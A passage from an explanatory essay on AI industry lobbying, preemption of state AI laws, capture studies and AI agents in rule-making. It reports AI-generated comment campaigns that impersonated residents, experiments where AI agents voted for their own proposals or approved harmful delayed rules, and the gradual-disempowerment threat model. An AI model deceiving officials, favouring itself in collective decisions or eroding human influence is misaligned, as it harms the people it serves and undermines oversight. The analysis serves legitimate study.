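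Under current rules, a national referendum is valid only if more than half of all eligible voters cast valid votes. Tisza won 54% of the vote on a turnout of 79%, or about 43% of the electorate, so its opponents could defeat the constitution by staying at home. Máté (2026) raises this risk in *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre*, in the same newspaper, and suggests that Magyar may try to get round it by legal manoeuvring.

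Tisza also wants a more proportional electoral system, so that a single party cannot easily win a constitutional majority, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos* (2026). This would make it harder for a future leader like Orbán to rewrite the constitution alone, and harder to repeal whatever Tisza writes in the meantime, good or bad. Magyar has said that the next election will take place under the new rules.

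## AI companies and the rules for AI

Governments are still writing most of the rules for AI, and the companies that will have to follow them can already afford any lobbyist they want. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on money in politics.

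In the United States, much of the dispute is about which level of government may set the rules. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have passed their own. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. Much of the industry would prefer preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

### Moratorium, ceiling or floor

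The first attempt at preemption failed in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, with President Trump's backing, and Senator Markey wrote to fellow Democrats urging them to block the attempt (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025).

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a conflicting state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. By late November no court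 had settled the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. For three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the affected laws, including the three states' safety laws and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more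 than 50 people.

Safety groups liked the duties better than the preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers before Congress passed it. The White House also had doubts, and had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

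In July the sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. The bill would preempt state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive.

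To illustrate the difference, suppose one state requires an AI developer to have an outside audit every six months, another requires one every two years, and a third requires none. The table shows how many audits a year each state's law and federal law together would require.

| State's own rule | No federal law | Ban on state rules, no federal rule | Federal ceiling of one a year | Federal floor of one a year |
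|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Every two years | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Senate rejected a proposal similar to the one in the third column. The July bill resembles the fourth, and Trahan's November proposal the fifth. Under a floor, a developer that sells its models everywhere would still have to meet the strictest state's rule, so a floor gives companies much less of what they want from preemption. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter, which is easy when the law sets a number of audits and hard when it sets a standard of care.

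Companies have good reason to want a federal ceiling. If each of the 50 states had an independent 5% chance of passing a strict safety law in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. To avoid such a law, the industry would have to win in every state, whereas with a federal ceiling it would have to win only once. Moving decisions to a distant capital weakened the local coalitions that Olson described, but AI companies already have lobbyists in Washington, so the move does little to weaken them.

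There is also a reasonable case for a single national rule. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so filing separate reports in fifty states adds paperwork without a matching gain in safety. Olson's reciprocal rule gives another reason not to leave regulation to the states. A state with 2% of national income bears only about 2% of the loss if its rule slows the whole industry, so it has little incentive to avoid that loss. But the state also receives only a small share of the benefit if its rule prevents a disaster elsewhere, so by the same logic states may regulate too little.

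The FRONTIER Act has been with two House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act was already law, and its requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for one.

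The European Commission at first ruled out delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay of up to 16 months as part of a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws at once. Under the amended Act, most of the high-risk rules apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

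*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the EU AI Act before it was fully in force. The companies got most of the extra time they asked for. But the Act's harmonised standards were also late, and a government might well postpone a rule that companies don't yet know how to follow. Industry pressure and late standards are hard to separate as explanations, because companies supplied many of the experts on the committee writing the standards. A delay also takes away some of the advantage of firms that prepared on time, because their slower competitors get longer to comply.

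### Two networks and one primary

Campaign finance records are firmer evidence of what AI companies and their investors are trying to do. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-linked political groups before the November 2026 congressional elections. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that do not have to name their donors.

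Two rival networks dominate the contest over AI rules. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First started months later to counter it and supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit associated with it on condition that the money is not used in elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because money for a group's other expenses can free funds for campaigning.

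The pattern of giving fits Olson's theory of collective action. If Congress adopted light rules, every AI developer and investor would benefit, including those who gave nothing. Andreessen and Horowitz apparently have enough at stake to provide a large share of the money themselves.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures for spending on Bores, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

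Bores lost, but one defeat is weak evidence about whether money helps. Even if campaign money worked like tickets in the lottery contest, those sums would have given his supporters only about a 65% chance of winning. Leading the Future didn't get what it wanted either, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Much of the $23 million probably cancelled out, as spending by evenly matched rivals tends to do.

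After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

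These defeats fit the theory of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, because here the costs were also concentrated. People near a planned data centre have a great deal at stake and can easily find one another. Once they had made the subject news, candidates could campaign on the AI industry's donations to their opponents.

Election results are a poor measure of influence, though. A network can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who are certain to win, and can still hope for their gratitude. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI networks. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, an overall success rate above 90%. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent on a colleague's primary may also decide not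 to propose a safety law, which no record would show.

The sums are still small compared with the industry's revenue. By some measures, American AI revenue had passed $100 billion in 2026, so $180 million is less than 0.2% of one year's sales. Like the comparison between defence contracts and campaign gifts, this one is flawed because it uses revenue rather than rent. Even so, AI companies could probably spend many times more if they thought it would work.

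Campaign Legal Center counts both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's as a small group of very rich donors who want candidates to adopt their preferred policies. This is fairer than treating one network as the industry's and the other as the public's. Public First's donors may be right about safety and Leading the Future's about innovation, but that has to be judged by the rules they want.

### What the studies of AI capture can prove

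Three recent studies look for capture of AI policy more directly, and each uses a kind of evidence with its own limits.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence through academic research. The interviewees worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Interviews are a good way to learn which channels informed people think are important and to choose what to study next, but they cannot show how often a channel changes a decision. The 17 experts may also share the same impressions because they read the same reports.

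Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and private meetings to ethics washing, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately and settled their differences by discussion, recording 249 instances in total. The most common justification given by companies and officials, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

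The total depends heavily on which articles they read. Twenty-five came from a set their own group had collected because the articles dealt with regulation and capture, and 40% of these mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, and only 3% of those mentioned it. Deciding what counted was also difficult. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

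The list also stretches the word capture. In nearly a third of the instances, a company disregarded an existing law or interpreted it in a self-serving way, often over privacy or copyright, which is different from getting the law changed. Lobbying counts as a mechanism whatever the lobbyist asks for, so a company that pressed for a stricter safety law would add to the total. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is a useful guide to where to look for capture, but its total of 249 is not a count of captured decisions.

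Companies know more about their products than regulators do, so they might win by overwhelming officials with technical material. The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tests this claim using public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It counts the evidence cited in each of the 2,664 comments that remained after very short comments and mass mailings were removed.

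Businesses cited less than other organisations. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as individual companies, which suggests that firms may leave formal arguments to the associations they fund. Organisations of every kind cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

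Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through information. That is reasonable, but citations are a poor measure of information that only a company has. A developer that briefly describes its own unpublished tests, without citing anything, may tell officials more than a university that cites thirty sources. The study also covers only what regulators received, not how they used it. Earlier work that it reviews found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies often cite a comment without changing the text in response. Companies can also speak to officials in private, and researchers cannot count those conversations.

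### Colorado's law under the three-part test

None of these studies follows one rule from proposal to outcome, as Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture requires. The test could be applied to Colorado's AI Act, which the state passed in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the Act in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

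The first step of the test is to define the public interest in a way that could be proved wrong. Suppose the testing in the 2024 Act would have cost companies $30 million a year. Dropping it hurt the public if it would have prevented $50 million of harm a year, but helped if it would have prevented only $20 million. EPIC identified what people lost but not how much it was worth. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but people can believe that and still think a particular law is badly designed.

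The next condition is that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. It clearly moved towards the industry's, because a duty to notify people costs companies less than a duty to test. Whether it moved away from the public interest depends on the missing estimate.

Finally, the industry must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the change. xAI stated its intention in its lawsuit, and the timing fits. But Polis had voiced doubts about the 2024 Act when he signed it and had asked legislators to revise it, and they had already postponed it once. The Justice Department's case and the threat to broadband funding gave the state further reasons to retreat, so Colorado might have rewritten the law even if xAI had never sued.

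The case therefore meets half of the second condition, and the rest is unproven. Records of who proposed the new wording, and an independent estimate of what the testing would have achieved, could settle most of it. The industry may itself have brought about the federal pressure. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to the incoming Trump administration produced clear "returns" in influence. The gifts came before the policies, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have adopted the same policies without them.

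### Weak rules or strict ones

People suspect AI companies of two opposite things. The more obvious suspicion is that they want weak rules, and Leading the Future's programme fits it. The programme's supporters reply that it is normal to want a national rulebook for a national market, and that some state laws may do more harm than good. This reply would be stronger if the proposals always replaced the state rules they removed with a federal one. The June draft did, but the provision that the Senate rejected in 2025 and the executive order did not.

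Critics also suspect that the leading companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. When Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that powerful AI models should need a government licence, they said that OpenAI was trying to keep out new competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. On this account, the safety researchers are the "Baptists", who sincerely support the rules, and the large developers are the "bootleggers", who profit from them.

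The details of the FRONTIER Act allow a partial check. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with size:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
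| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Also give a licensed verification body continuing access to assess the framework |

Few small firms can train a model of that size, so almost none are covered. Among covered firms, the burden is still heavier for the smaller ones. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take about 1.5% of the development budget of a company spending $1 billion over three years, and 0.15% for one spending $10 billion. Neither share looks large enough to drive a company out of the market.

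One change between the June draft and the July bill does affect newcomers. The draft's main duties began at $500 million in revenue, so they would not have applied to a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending. The July bill covers such a company. It might be a well-funded challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic, but its model might also be as dangerous as theirs, which would be a safety reason to cover it. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds later by regulation, which would exempt more firms.

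A rule can favour a company even when it exempts small rivals. If one developer already spends $10 million on testing each model and a competitor spends $2 million, a law that requires $10 million adds nothing to the first developer's costs and $8 million per model to the competitor's. The first developer gains from the law, but it also had a legitimate complaint before, because the competitor could undercut it by testing less. A company that sincerely wants safer AI and one that wants to hurt its rivals might therefore lobby for the same clause.

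Examining companies' motives will seldom settle the argument, so it makes more sense to ask what each clause would achieve and whether one that costs less to comply with would work as well. A requirement to report dangerous incidents is hard to explain as a barrier to entry, but a licence that only firms with a long record could obtain would be much easier to explain that way. A company can deserve support on one clause and suspicion on another, for instance if it backs federal safety duties but also wants them to displace stronger state ones.

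### Rules that companies write for themselves

Until a law requires more, the most detailed rules on AI safety are those that developers adopt voluntarily. Several developers have published frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply, and each can amend its own framework.

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have loosened their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world may end up less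 safe if careful developers stop while others continue.

A company that pauses AI development alone bears the whole burden of a benefit that everyone shares, which is Olson's free-rider problem. This is why voluntary promises weaken under competition, and it is also a strong reason for a law that binds all competitors. A company that uses this argument against pausing alone has a weak case if it also opposes such a law.

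Companies also have legitimate reasons to change their frameworks. Nobody in 2023 could predict which tests would be useful three years later, and a framework that companies could not amend would lock in early mistakes. But outsiders have no say in the changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would still write their own frameworks, but a federal official would set minimum requirements and the criteria for a material change. A developer that broke its own published framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

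A company's charter can also restrain it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the structure it chose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders therefore have almost no control.

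The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. If they owned 10% of the company between them, they would keep 2%, so they would bear $2 of every $100 the company lost instead of $10. Olson's reciprocal rule suggests that they would then have less reason to avoid costly mistakes. They would also gain less from putting profit ahead of safety, which is presumably one reason the pledge appeals to them. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

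OpenAI went through a comparable change a year earlier, in October 2025. A non-profit had controlled the company and capped investors' returns. OpenAI removed the cap and became a more conventional corporation, in which the non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter and the power to appoint the board. State law gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware authority over charities, so they were able to negotiate conditions before letting the change go ahead. In this case, officials outside the company had a say in whether it could rewrite its own rules.

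Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no end date, but its powers can be amended. How much it restrains the company will depend on who has to agree to an amendment and whether any of them would lose money by refusing.

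## AI agents as lobbyists and rule-makers

AI companies lobby over the rules for AI, and anyone can use their products to lobby over any rule. A program can read a 269-page bill in minutes, work out what it would cost a particular household and draft an amendment. Most people who lose from a privilege never do any of this, because the effort outweighs what they have at stake. If AI reduced that effort enough, these scattered losers might be able to fight back, but the groups that already lobby would also find their work easier.

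### When a whole campaign costs less than €20

In the town of 1,000 customers, the privilege cost each person €20. By Olson's condition for free riding, any customer would pay for the whole campaign against it if the campaign cost less than €20. No lobbyist works for that price, but an AI agent might, and a group far too large to organise would then act on its shared interest as a small group does.

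Cheaper letters would not have the same effect. Suppose a customer's agent can write to the council for €1, and each extra letter raises the chance of defeating the privilege by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth two cents to the customer, who is still better off leaving the writing to others. Free riding therefore persists unless one agent can defeat the privilege alone or people can bind themselves to act together.

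In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, hopes that AI agents will let people bargain directly over decisions that affect them. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbours could strike a deal that left both better off, without regulation. Krier expects personal AI agents to find everyone a decision affects, agree on terms and check that people keep to them. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a factory's emissions almost instantly and name a price for accepting them. People who would benefit from new housing could form a coalition too, and make those who block it pay for the loss.

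In the town, each customer could pledge to pay €1 only if 600 others pledge too. Nobody would then risk paying for a campaign that fails, although some would still hold back, hoping that 600 others sign.

Agents could also help people who never hear about a decision. Kosters's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* cites survey data showing that only 9% of Americans attended a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023. In 97 Massachusetts towns and cities, people who took part in planning meetings were more likely than others to be older, male and homeowners. An agent could tell a busy parent that the school board plans to cut after-school classes and summarise the arguments on each side.

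Bargaining still requires someone to decide who starts with which rights. Suppose a factory would gain €300,000 from polluting, and 10,000 residents would lose €50 each, or €500,000 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory cannot afford to buy it from them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can pay it between €300,000 and €500,000 to stop. The air stays clean either way, but the residents are at least €300,000 better off in the first case. Krier leaves the choice of starting rights to democratic politics, which he describes as slow and captured. The factory would have a strong reason to lobby over that choice, so if bargaining were easy, the contest over rules would concentrate on the starting rights.

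### What incumbents can do about it

AI might instead weaken coalitions by taking away the income they depend on. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* applies this idea to German tax advisers, who have reason to oppose simplifying the tax code because they earn their living from its complexity. If AI prepared tax returns cheaply, the advisers would have less money for lobbying and reform would become easier. But taxpayers might also have less reason to want reform. A code simple enough to need no help would save €300 for a taxpayer who pays an adviser that much, but only €20 for one who uses a €20 program. With less at stake for both sides, the complicated code might survive.

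The essay predicts that the advisers will act before their income disappears. They could ask for a law that makes AI-prepared returns invalid without a certified professional's stamp, citing privacy or liability. If the stamp cost €150, the taxpayer would pay €170 instead of €20, and the advisers would keep half their old fee for much less work. Olson expected coalitions to resist new technology in this way. The stamp might still be worth having if programs made expensive mistakes, but even then, requiring software makers to insure their customers could protect taxpayers for less.

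Even if no such law passed, better-funded groups might run better agents. A reader who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute blog raised this objection and added that agents could differ in ability much more than people do. Krier argues that costs will keep falling, as they did for phones, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He also proposes vouchers that would give poorer people an agent for legal and political matters. The phone is a weak comparison, because a firm that runs a thousand agents for a month will get more analysis than a household that runs one for an hour. A voter's agent may also come from a company with its own interest in the vote. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets, points out that firms will design the agents and make money from them.

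Cheaper lobbying may not reduce total spending on lobbying. In the contest model with a prize of 100, only two players entered when the entry cost was 12, and they spent 74 in total. If AI cut the entry cost to 1, ten players could enter, and they would spend 100 in total, the full value of the prize.

### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted on fees of $50 for new gas water heaters and $100 for new gas furnaces. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The authority's board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal, although most items on its agenda attract a handful of comments. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

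Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, which used CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". He did not say who had paid for it. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

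The authority's staff became suspicious of the emails, analysed their wording and technical data, and contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The authority drew no firm conclusion about whether AI had written the emails. The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the campaign had used AI either, and CiviClick did not respond to its requests for comment.

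The campaign's effect on the vote is also uncertain, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, about 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The strict test for capture requires evidence of both intent and influence, and only the campaign's intent is documented.

A second case followed near San Francisco, where the regional air district plans to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 emails about the plan, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Some of the residents named as senders said they had written nothing. The district's staff recommended a year's delay. Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the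 quarter when the council was campaigning, but the council did not answer questions about what the money was for. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, and describes similar concerns about the Bay Area emails.

### What a letter is worth

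If writing a letter takes an evening, a council that receives 100 letters knows that at least 100 people cared enough to give up an evening. The council learns much less when an agent can write each letter in a second. The California senator Christopher Cabaldon made this argument for a bill he introduced after the Los Angeles emails. Another reader of Krier's essay argued more generally that some of the effort Krier wants to remove is a useful sign of what people really want.

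Officials who stop trusting letters will probably rely more on meetings, where companies already have the advantage. That would most hurt people whose only way of being heard is to write.

Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026 (text reprinted in GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). Under the law, AI systems do not count as members of the public who may comment on rules or request records, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would.

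The law addresses forged comments better than it addresses mass commenting. A campaign that persuades 20,000 real people to each approve an AI-drafted email could remain legal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), records objections from two civil liberties groups. They argued that agencies have no clear way to tell which comments come from AI, and that trying to find out could mean questioning people who are entitled to comment anonymously.

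The analysis describes a British service called Objector, which scans planning applications, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches. A couple in Kent built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. In this case AI helped people without a lobbyist, but they were neighbours with a strong stake in stopping a project, and such neighbours already dominate planning meetings. The people who would have used the building had no comparable tool.

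### Five agents and a lake

Organisations are also beginning to let AI agents make rules for one another. Rehm (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. An agent needs seven fish a round and must leave the game for good if it runs out of both fish and savings.

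After fishing, the agents talk and may each propose a law, written as a short computer program. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. A majority can then enact it, and it runs automatically in every later round.

Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, used eight AI models and five runs per model, so each figure below is the share of 40 runs that lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving. Expelling a member did not count as starvation.

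| Lake | Catch it can sustain, against a need of 35 | Agents cannot make laws | Agents can make laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 by the end | 5% | 5% |
| Too small for five | 28 by the end | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 3.5% of the time, or 21% of the time after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made. The gain disappeared when fish were scarce.

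The agents proposed the measure that would save the group but rarely passed it. About one in six of their 2,171 proposals would have expelled a member named on the ballot, and only 1.6% of those passed. When the lake was too small for five agents, those facing expulsion voted in favour 6% of the time, and the others did so only 18% of the time. Survival rose to 15% when one agent could enact laws alone, but this rise could be due to chance.

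Two other changes each raised survival to 27.5%. One gave the agents more time to reason, and all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. The other gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. A coalition that blocks a painful change may therefore give way if the losers can be compensated. Dublin's later buyers of taxi licences, who had mortgaged their houses, might have fought the opening of the market less fiercely if they had been compensated.

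### Harm that arrives later

Rehm also tested how a proposal's form affects the vote. He took a conservation law that agents had passed in one of the games, which included a clause expelling a member under certain conditions, and changed the conditions so that the expulsion happened either immediately or in a later round. When the expulsion was immediate, the preview named the victim, and voters approved the law on 8% of ballots. When it was delayed, the preview showed no effects, and they approved it on 55%. If five voters decided independently at those rates, the law would win a majority about 0.5% of the time with an immediate expulsion and 59% with a delayed one.

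Lack of awareness of the clause does not fully explain the votes. When the expulsion was delayed, two thirds of voters who saw the usual one-line summary mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes. Showing voters the full program instead lowered approval of the delayed version from 74% to 35%, and approval of the immediate version fell proportionally more, from 12% to 4%. A plain sentence naming the future victim cut overall approval of the delayed law from 55% to 33%, still four times the rate for immediate expulsion.

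A drafter may therefore be able to get a harmful rule past such voters without hiding it, by postponing the harm and leaving the losers unnamed. Publishing the text is a weak defence against this. A better one would be to simulate the law up to the point where the clause takes effect and show voters who loses, which is easy when the law is a program and much harder with an ordinary statute.

Buchanan and Tullock wanted people to choose rules without knowing who would lose, so that they would judge them fairly. Rehm's agents approved their own later removal as readily as another agent's, but turned against it when the ballot named them. The same uncertainty can also help a drafter who already knows whom a rule will harm.

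Instructions mattered even more than timing. When the lake was too small, a sentence about duty to the community led agents to accept their own removal 91% of the time, and a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%. So whoever writes the agents' instructions may have more power than the voters. Rehm tested only one delayed law, with AI voters from a handful of model families, so the percentages should not be applied to human legislatures.

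### Who sets the rules for the agents

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), an experiment modelled on Suber's game Nomic, AI models proposed rules for four dilemmas in AI regulation, argued for them and voted. A winning proposal earned ten points and nobody enforced it, so the models had a stake in winning but none in the law itself. When ten different models played together, they voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time. In groups of five copies of one model, the rate reached 87%.

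Asutosh Hota and Jussi Jokinen conclude that diversity in a group of AI agents reduces self-promotion. They also find that agents in mixed groups returned votes to earlier supporters 16% of the time, compared with 45% in other groups. Group size may explain part of both differences, because an agent voting at random would pick a given member 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five. Self-voting rates of 87% are still far above chance.

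Agents may also gain more from changing the rules than from playing well under them. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of market rules. When a central system matched all bids and offers, the agents together gained about 106 of a possible 120 a round, and buyers received less than half of that. When sellers posted prices and buyers chose among them, the total fell to about 80, but buyers received about 67. Buyers with a vote on the rules would gain more by choosing posted prices, although the group as a whole would gain about 26 less. The agents had no such vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have voted this way.

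One defence is to prevent agents from changing the most important rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents write their working rules as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. People write the foundational rules, which no agent can amend, and set the minimum number of voters and the conditions for halting a suspicious agent. Agents may set budgets, deadlines and quality requirements. Every agent has a human owner who is accountable for what it does.

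Keeping the amendment power entirely out of the agents' reach avoids the weakness of Hungary's four-fifths clause, which a smaller majority could delete. But it also makes the people who hold that power, and the system's built-in agents that translate decisions into code, the obvious targets for anyone who wants a different rule. Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang rely on owners being able to read the agents' laws, but Rehm's voters read the program and many still approved the delayed expulsion. Ruan and Zhang designed a test with up to 1,000 agents, but Rehm notes that they report no completed evaluation.

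### Rulers who no longer need workers

In Olson's account, rulers spare their subjects because they live off what the subjects produce. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that when AI does this work instead, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden AI takeover. They add that this loss could amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

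| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Firms and states serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and co-operation | Suggestive history, including faster growth of European cities under less autocratic rulers |
| AI will do most of that work better or more cheaply | AI already does some of it. "Most" is a forecast |
| Competition will push firms and states to replace people even if their leaders have doubts | Conjecture, though competition has already weakened AI companies' voluntary safety promises |
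| Votes and consumer choice will not protect people whose work nobody needs | Conjecture |
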